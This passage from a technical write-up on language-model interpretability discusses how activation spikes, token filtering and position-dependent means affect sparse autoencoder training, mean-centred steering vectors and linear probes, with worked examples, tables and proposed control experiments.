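On ordinary tokens, filtering did about as well as PC1 removal in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, and slightly better than no preprocessing. But the SAEs trained with filtering reconstructed the excluded tokens poorly. In GPT-2, total FVU on all tokens was 3.5, so predicting the mean for every token would have been much more accurate.

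In Qwen, filtering also made the reconstruction of ordinary tokens 23% worse than with the standard SAE. Delisle and Tan do not explain this, but the order of the steps may have contributed. They describe the filter in terms of centered norms, which suggests that they computed the global mean before removing the spikes. Ordinary tokens would then keep the shift of about 280 that Qwen's spikes cause. The scores are consistent with this, since PC1 accounts for about 95% of the squared length of Qwen's ordinary tokens around the mean that Delisle and Tan used for scoring.

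The SAE's own offset b could absorb the shift, but it starts at zero and moves slowly. Delisle and Tan trained for 20,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0003. Adam usually changes each number by no more than about the learning rate per step, so each coordinate of b can move by roughly 6 in total. If the shift lies mainly in a few coordinates, as spikes do, latents have to reconstruct most of it on every token. The standard SAE had the same problem, so the slow offset could explain why both SAEs did worse than PC1 removal, but not why filtering did worse than no filtering.

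Recomputing the mean after filtering would avoid the shift. Another solution is to start b at the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the activations. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, did this on Anthropic's advice. It seemed to prevent uninterpretable latents that were active on many tokens and had made the scores of earlier SAEs misleadingly good. In some of these SAEs, the final b was closer to the geometric median than to the mean.

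Spikes hardly affect the geometric median because every activation pulls on it equally hard, regardless of distance. If ordinary activations are typically a distance r from their center and a fraction p of activations are spikes at distance S, the spikes shift the geometric median by about p · r/(1 − p) and the mean by p · S. For GPT-2, with p = 0.014 and r = 64, the geometric median shifts by about 0.9 and the mean by about 42.

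### Sequence length and the score

Leaving out the first token also changes the score of an SAE that someone else has already trained. This table gives results for the published Pythia 160M SAE whose total FVU rose fivefold with sequence length.

| Sequence length | First token | PC1's share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | included | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 128 | left out | 80% | 0.040 | 0.203 |
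| 512 | included | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 512 | left out | 55% | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | included | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

At 128 tokens, leaving out the first token raises total FVU by two thirds, although the SAE is the same and content FVU hardly changes. Total FVU still doubles between 128 and 512 tokens, because Pythia's later spikes remain.

These figures fit a simple model in which each sequence contains the same number of spikes, whatever its length L. The ratio of PC1's variance to the rest is then proportional to 1/L, which gives

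PC1's share ≈ A / (A + L)

where A is a constant for each model and layer. The result for 128 tokens, with the first token included, gives A ≈ 900. The formula then predicts shares of 64% at 512 tokens and 31% at 2,049, close to the measured 67% and 33%. Total FVU is roughly content FVU times L/(A + L), so it rises with length even if the SAE reconstructs content equally well everywhere.

Delisle and Tan trained on texts of at most 128 tokens, so their results probably overstate the problem for SAEs trained on long sequences. The size of the overstatement depends on the model. Their texts average about 79 tokens in Qwen 2.5 7B, which gives A ≈ 60,000. If the number of spikes per text is constant there too, PC1 would still account for about 97% of the variance at 2,048 tokens. For GPT-2, A is about 2,200, and PC1's share would fall to 68% at 1,024 tokens.

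The choice of tokens can also affect the next-token loss. A commenter who tested Bloom's SAEs found much higher losses with reconstructed activations than Bloom had reported, and suspected differences in padding and tokenization. Padding is easy to predict, so including it artificially lowers the average loss. Published scores should therefore come with the sequence length, the tokenizer settings and a list of the excluded tokens.

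### Reasons to keep these tokens

Some models depend heavily on their spikes. Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the output of a single early feed-forward block, chosen because it writes strongly along that direction. The loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.58 to 10.11 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Restoring the original PC1 component at the middle layer barely lowered the loss in Llama (to 10.82) and raised it slightly in Qwen (to 10.38). The layers in between evidently depend on the spike, probably because it creates the attention sinks. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the same edit changed the loss by less than 0.02.

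This is a reason to keep the spikes in the running model, which is possible even if the SAE is never given them. Whether to train the SAE on them depends on its purpose. A researcher looking for features of content loses little by leaving out the first token in GPT-2 or the BOS token in Llama, but an explanation of how attention works at later layers has to include the sink.

Special tokens in chat models are a different case, because they mark who is speaking and where each message begins. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, compared three ways of training SAEs for chat models:

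- **Packed web text**, cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens.
- **Packed conversations**, cut into blocks in the same way.
- **Separate conversations**, each run through the model on its own in the model's chat format. They call this method FAST.

An SAE trained on web text should see almost no chat markers. In a standard SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B, the squared error on special tokens was 23 times as high with web text as with FAST, and 1.8 times as high with packed conversations. In an SAE whose latents switch on only above a learned threshold, the ratios were 54 and 3.2. Most of the improvement in these SAEs therefore came from training on conversations. Processing conversations separately had a larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where the error with packed conversations was about six times as high as with FAST at the same length limit.

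These comparisons suggest that an SAE trained without chat markers will reconstruct those markers poorly. But they do not isolate the effect of the special tokens, because web text also differs from conversations in content.

Li and colleagues also steered models with latents linked to special tokens, such as the marker that opens a speaker's turn. They used 1,010 instructions and strengths from 0 to 200. Answers became more engaging and relevant at strengths of 15 to 50, but repetitive above 100. The researchers take this as evidence that these latents encode essential reasoning abilities. The result doesn't establish that, because moderate steering along other directions might also improve answers. Steering equally strongly with latents for ordinary words would help test this.

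The result is stronger evidence for keeping chat markers than for keeping the first token. If a conversation opens with a chat marker, leaving out position 0 drops only that marker, while excluding all special tokens also drops the markers for every later turn. Researchers who study chat models should therefore exclude all special tokens only if they have checked that the later markers have spikes.

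### Choosing a remedy

Dropping tokens by index is the simplest remedy, and it works for GPT-2, and for Llama and Gemma with a BOS token. It needs no cutoff and removes one token per text. It fails if padding shifts the columns, if several documents share a sequence, or if later tokens also have spikes.

Dropping tokens by norm covers all these cases, but it requires a cutoff for each model and layer. It also removes whatever content the spike tokens carry. This matters little for a spike at the first token, which has no context, but more in Pythia and Qwen, where some spike tokens come after other text. For instance, if the filter removed periods, a latent for the end of a sentence would lose some of its best examples.

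PC1 removal keeps every token, so the SAE can still learn the content of spike tokens. In Pythia 1.4B, the size of the PC1 component correlates almost perfectly with the activation's norm, even when the first token is left out, so the method targets the same outliers as a norm filter. But it also removes the PC1 component of ordinary tokens, so no latent can represent that part of their activations. Of the two remedies tested, only PC1 removal worked on ordinary tokens in Qwen.

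An SAE trained with either kind of exclusion can still run inside the model if the researcher replaces only the activations of ordinary tokens with reconstructions and leaves those of excluded tokens unchanged. Delisle and Tan measured the loss of filtered SAEs while replacing the activations of all tokens, including those excluded from training, so their results do not show how well filtering works when excluded tokens keep their original activations. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the errors on ordinary tokens suggest that the loss would then be close to that of PC1 removal.

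## Experiments on centering in probing and steering

Subtracting a global mean can greatly improve a steering vector built from a single set of texts, but it makes no difference to an unpenalized linear probe with an intercept. The most direct evidence about position comes from probes on reasoning text, where position explained only a small part of the accuracy. A brief search found no experiment that subtracts position means before training a concept probe or building a steering vector. The case for doing so therefore depends on the derivations and on experiments that vary the texts, the token positions or the reference mean.

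### Steering with a single set of texts

A mean-difference vector needs a contrasting set of texts, and some targets, such as fantasy stories, have no obvious opposite. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, replaced the contrasting set with ordinary text:

v = mean(x | target texts) − mean(x | training-like text)

For GPT-2, the ordinary text was 200 entries from an open copy of its training data. The vector was added at one layer, at the last token of the prompt.

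An example shows why centering should help. Suppose all activations share an offset of (10, 0), and the target texts add 2 along the second coordinate. The uncentered vector is (10, 2). Adding three times this vector to an activation of (10, 0) gives (40, 6), whose second coordinate is 0.15 after scaling to length 1. The centered vector is (0, 2). Adding three times this vector to the same activation gives (10, 6), whose second coordinate is 0.51 after scaling. Most of the uncentered vector only lengthens the activation along the shared offset, so the concept makes up a smaller share of the next block's input.

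Jorgensen and colleagues tested centering on three kinds of task. In the toxicity test, GPT-2 Small continued 95 toxic comments, each cut in half. The researchers made one steering vector from short loving texts written by GPT-3.5, and tested it with and without centering. They made another from non-toxic comments, and a third by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love". Separate models scored the continuations for toxicity and sentiment, and the researchers chose the strength for each method that gave the lowest toxicity. The centered vector from the loving texts did best on both scores. But neither score measures fluency, and some of the continuations in the paper's appendix are repetitive declarations of love.

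In the genre test, GPT-2 Small continued fantasy, science fiction and sports stories while a vector steered it toward another genre. Steering made words typical of the target genre more frequent and words typical of the original genre rarer. The test compared steering with no steering, so it does not show what centering contributed. The effect of centering is clearer in the words that each vector promotes most strongly when multiplied by the model's output matrix. At layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the uncentered vectors for all three genres had the same top five: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centering, the lists included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "triumph" for sports.

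The clearest results are for function vectors, which are average activations on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding such a vector should make the model perform the task without examples. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, centering raised the average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. Centering did not help at every layer, and how strongly a layer's activations shared an offset did not seem to predict whether it would help there.

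### How text length enters a pooled average

The formula for mean-centring pools all token positions in both averages and does not match them. The loving texts had four lines, while the ordinary entries could have up to 500 tokens, so first tokens made up a larger share of the loving texts. Suppose the loving texts average 50 tokens and the ordinary ones 300. With the earlier estimate of 3,000 for the length of GPT-2's spikes at a middle layer, the difference in length adds

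(1/50 − 1/300) × 3,000 = 50

along the spike direction. This is nearly as long as the typical distance of 64 between an ordinary activation and the mean. The sensible word lists for the genre vectors show that content survived, but a spike component might not favor any particular words, so they do not rule one out.

Jorgensen and colleagues do not say which token positions the subtracted mean covered in their function-vector experiments. If the average over task prompts comes from the last token and the reference mean comes from all tokens, the function vector also contains an offset due to the last token's position. This offset could explain part of the gain or loss at a given layer. Taking the reference mean from the last tokens of unrelated prompts of the same length would remove this uncertainty.

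A more closely matched reference set can also remove unwanted content. ojorgensen first subtracted a general mean from the average activation over sports stories, and the words the resulting vector promoted most included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding". Subtracting the average over stories of several genres instead gave "applause", "cheering" and "spectators". This multi-genre average removes what stories have in common, such as dramatic language, and if the stories are about equally long, it also removes most of the position offset. This single example shows why a matched set of texts can work better than a general mean, even one computed separately for each position.

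### Contrast pairs at one place in the prompt

Many researchers avoid pooling by taking activations from one place in each text, often the end of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this to find a direction for refusing harmful requests. If that place has the same absolute position in both sets of texts, there is no position bias and position centering is redundant.

Tokens at the same place counted from the end of the prompt can have different absolute positions. If the harmless requests are ten tokens longer on average than the harmful ones, the last token of the chat template comes ten positions later on average, even though it is the same token in every prompt. Researchers should therefore compare the two distributions of prompt length before treating the pairs as matched. For long prompts the remaining bias is probably small, because the measured position effects on attention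 scores faded after about 25 tokens.

Choosing which token positions to take activations from can matter more than correcting for position. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors from the boundary where the model is about to carry out a task with vectors averaged over answers, or over prompts and answers. Projecting the main boundary direction out of the averaged vectors lowered steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points for the prompt-and-answer vectors, and by less for the answer-only vectors, which had worked poorly to begin with. This suggests that a pooled average works partly because it includes a few informative positions. In an average over 50 tokens, one such position has a weight of only 2%, and subtracting position means would not increase that weight.

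### Replacing a direction instead of adding to it

Removing the whole offset is the wrong choice if a researcher replaces an activation's direction instead of adding a vector to it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer and copied each one into the last position of a second prompt, which asked for only the answer. They labeled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise.

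For each question, they averaged the recovering activations (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻) and turned the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point along

c⁺ − λc⁻

while keeping its length. If c⁻ = m and c⁺ = m + δ, this direction is the same as that of

m + δ/(1 − λ)

Setting λ = 0.5 keeps the shared average m and doubles the difference δ. Setting λ = 1, which gives the usual mean difference, would remove m and make the new activation unlike any that the model normally produces. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged over 25 tasks was 80% with λ = 0, 85% with λ = 0.5 and 83% with λ = 0.75, compared with 46% for the answer-only prompt with unchanged activations. The procedure cannot be used to answer new questions, because its labels depend on knowing the correct answers.

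Recovering activations tend to come earlier in the reasoning than failed ones, so δ also contains a difference in position. That difference should point in a similar direction for all questions, so averaging over them should preserve it. But when Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy returned to 46%. A shared position offset is therefore not enough to produce the gain.

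### Which mean to subtract

The choice of reference mean matters most when a non-linear step follows the subtraction. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) subtract a mean from each activation and keep only the sign of each coordinate. If a coordinate varies between 4 and 6, subtracting 5 gives both positive and negative values, but subtracting 1 gives only positive values, so the sign carries no information about the coordinate's variation. A linear probe trained on the coordinates' full values would not have this problem, because its intercept can absorb any fixed shift.

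The researchers built a dictionary of sign patterns from the output matrix of Gemma 3 4B, without training, and compared it with a trained SAE. They classified documents using the k most useful entries of each dictionary and varied only the mean they subtracted before taking signs. The table shows the sign dictionary's accuracy minus the SAE's, in percentage points, averaged over two datasets and three seeds.

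| Mean subtracted | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | −5.9 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| Running text | −1.8 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Wikipedia text | −1.4 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

With one entry, replacing the single-token mean with a running-text mean closed about 70% of the gap. The two means had opposite signs in 48.5% of coordinates, close to the 50% expected for unrelated vectors. The choice of corpus mattered far less, since results with the running-text and Wikipedia means differed by at most 0.4 points. Nalagatla and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9995 between means from unrelated corpora. A few very large coordinates alone could produce this correlation, so the similar accuracies are better evidence that the means are interchangeable here.

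This experiment comes close to testing position means. To compute the single-token mean, the researchers ran each vocabulary token through the model after a BOS token and read its activation at position 1. The first token of an ordinary text also has only the BOS token before it, so its activation is the same as in the single-token run. The single-token mean is therefore a position mean for position 1, except that it gives rare and common tokens equal weight.

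The results show that the single-token mean is a poor center for activations from whole documents, but they don't show whether position or token frequency is responsible. Position is a plausible cause because the first few positions have distinctive means. Averaging the activations at the first token of many running texts would give a mean for position 1 with natural token frequencies. If that mean performed as badly as the single-token mean, position would be the more likely explanation.

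The same study roughly tests transfer from an early position to later ones. Sign patterns that identified a concept in isolated tokens also detected it in running text, with an average AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96 across four models, compared with above 0.99 for isolated tokens. About 58% of coordinates kept the sign expected for the concept. Concept information thus transfers well, but not perfectly, from position 1. Running text also adds context, so the decline doesn't reflect position alone.

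*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) computes position means from random text, averaging activations at each position over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000, and looks for coordinates that rise or fall steadily with position. The goal was to reduce a model's tendency to favor information at certain places in the prompt, not to improve a concept vector. Means from random strings would avoid the shrinkage derived earlier, since no concept can be more common at one position than at another.

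### Final-position and averaged probes

Probing the last token and probing the average over tokens can give different results for the same feature. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied whether a latent's correlation with the model's output predicts the effect of changing that latent. They used one SAE each for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts from eleven tasks.

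They compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and number of tokens, so the last tokens being compared were always at the same position. When they pooled all prompts of a task instead, differences between these groups accounted for a median of 63% to 82% of a probe's coefficient, depending on the model. This shows how much a pooled probe can depend on the mix of prompts, but the figure combines the effects of answer and prompt length, so it doesn't measure the effect of position alone.

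A final-position probe cannot detect a latent that is active only earlier in the text. Guo and colleagues found this problem in 213 of the 756 latent-task pairs they examined, even though a gradient calculation predicted that removing the latent would have a noticeable effect. Averaging over positions mostly solved this problem, but the averaged probes still overstated the effects of interventions overall.

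Adding other positions to a regression can also reverse the sign of the final position's coefficient, which happened in 108 of 361 pairs. Suppose the output is 2a − b, where a and b are a latent's scores at the second-to-last and last tokens. If a and b are nearly equal, a probe that uses only b has a coefficient of about 1, while a probe that uses both has a coefficient of −1 for b. A probe's coefficient can therefore have the opposite sign from the direct effect of changing the latent at that position.

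If an average activation includes the first token, it depends on the length of the text. A first-token spike of 3,000 contributes 60 to the average for a 50-token text and 30 to the average for a 100-token text. A linear probe can use this difference to tell short texts from long ones, and therefore to separate any classes that differ in length. Guo and colleagues leave out the first position, which prevents this in models where no later token has a spike. Subtracting the position mean would also prevent it, and would remove the smaller shift that comes from averaging over more late positions in longer texts.

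Even with matched positions, a probe's coefficient poorly predicts the strength of a steering effect. Among the latents with the largest coefficients, the median coefficient was roughly 130 to 400 times the median effect of a small steering change. Gradients predicted the effect almost exactly. Position centering may therefore give a cleaner probe direction without making it a better steering direction, so researchers need to test the two uses separately.

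### Measuring how much a probe relies on position

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether their probes for recovering activations relied on position. A probe could score well by estimating where in the reasoning an activation came from and predicting the success rate at that position. They standardized each coordinate with one mean and one standard deviation for all positions, and put all activations from the same question in either the training set or the test set. Then they retrained the probes on two kinds of altered labels.

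| Training labels | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for all activations at a position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled among activations at the same position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Shuffling labels within positions keeps the success rate at each position but breaks the link between a label and its activation. The resulting AUROC shows how much a probe can gain from those success rates, and it is only slightly above chance (0.5). The random labels instead test how well a probe can identify individual positions. The shuffled labels are the more relevant control here because real success rates probably change gradually from one position to the next, while the random labels change arbitrarily.

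The real probes beat the shuffled ones in all 25 tasks on both models. The smallest margin was 0.04, for Qwen on questions about causal judgment, where the real probe reached only 0.52. So probes without position centering can detect more than position, at least when position predicts the label only weakly. The results do not cover concepts that occur mostly at the beginning or end of texts.

Mehrafarin and Konstas may underestimate the influence of position, because they trained the control probes with the weight penalty chosen for the real probe. A control probe might have reached a higher AUROC with a weaker penalty. Choosing the penalty separately for each kind of label would settle this.

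*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) compares a full decoder of brain recordings with one that receives only position, and subtracts the position-only gain. It also measures whether the position-only predictions differ between positions. A baseline that makes the same prediction everywhere will show no gain, even if position is informative. A low position-only score for a language-model probe is likewise convincing only if the baseline's predictions vary along the text.

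### A test to separate concept from position

The most informative test changes the relation between concept and position after training. In the earlier example, the activation has one coordinate, equal to 10 for late tokens and 0 for early ones, plus 1 if the concept is present. In the training texts, 90% of late tokens and 10% of early tokens have the concept. The table shows how least-squares probes trained on these texts would do on new texts. The centered probe uses position means from the training texts.

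| Late tokens with the concept in the test texts | Accuracy, raw probe | AUROC, raw probe | Accuracy, position-centered probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.99 | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.19 | 100% |

Early tokens have the opposite shares in each row. The raw probe's accuracy equals that of a rule that answers "concept" for every late token. Its AUROC of 0.99 on texts like the training set hides this, but the reversed texts in the last row reveal it. The raw probe would still have an AUROC of 1 if the researcher compared only tokens at the same position, because the concept always raises the coordinate by 1. A full test needs both that comparison, which shows whether the probe's direction contains the concept, and accuracy on reversed texts, which also shows whether one threshold works at all positions.

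If reversed texts are hard to find, a researcher can train on early tokens and test on late ones. In the example, a raw probe trained on early tokens would label every late token as having the concept, since all late values are at least 10. Centering late tokens on their own mean would correct the shift if the concept is equally common in early and late tokens. If it is not, centering also moves the threshold, and the researcher needs unlabeled text from another corpus to estimate the position means.

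The position means must not include the test texts. Suppose the activations are pure noise, with ten texts at each of two positions. The concept is present in nine of the ten late texts and one of the ten early texts. The researcher subtracts each position's mean over all ten texts, then holds out one text per position for testing. If there are more coordinates than training texts, a probe can fit the noise perfectly, giving a score of 1 to every training text with the concept and −1 to the others.

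Because the ten centered activations at a position sum to zero, the held-out activation is minus the sum of the other nine. If the held-out late text has the concept, eight of the other nine do too, so its score is −(8 − 1) = −7 and the probe is wrong by a wide margin. If the held-out text is the one without the concept, the score is −9 and the probe is right. The signs are reversed at the early position, so accuracy is 10% at both positions, compared with 50% by chance. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that centering destroyed the concept. Computing the means from the training texts alone prevents the error. The effect also weakens when training texts far outnumber coordinates, because the probe can no longer fit the noise.

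A steering test would start with two sets of texts that differ in both concept and length. The researcher would build four vectors from them, one by pooling all tokens, one after leaving out the first token, one after position centering, and one from a subset of the texts with matched positions. All four should have the same norm when added to the model, because differences in strength could otherwise hide differences in direction.

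The test also needs a placebo vector that carries information about position but not about the concept. The bias formula gives one, Σ_t (p₁(t) − p₀(t)) μ_t, where the means μ_t are computed on general text. Adding this placebo at the same strength it has in the pooled vector would show how much of the steering effect comes from position. If the placebo changes the fluency of the output but not the measured concept, position centering would mainly reduce side effects. If it also changes the measured concept, the pooled vector works partly because of the lengths of the texts used to build it.
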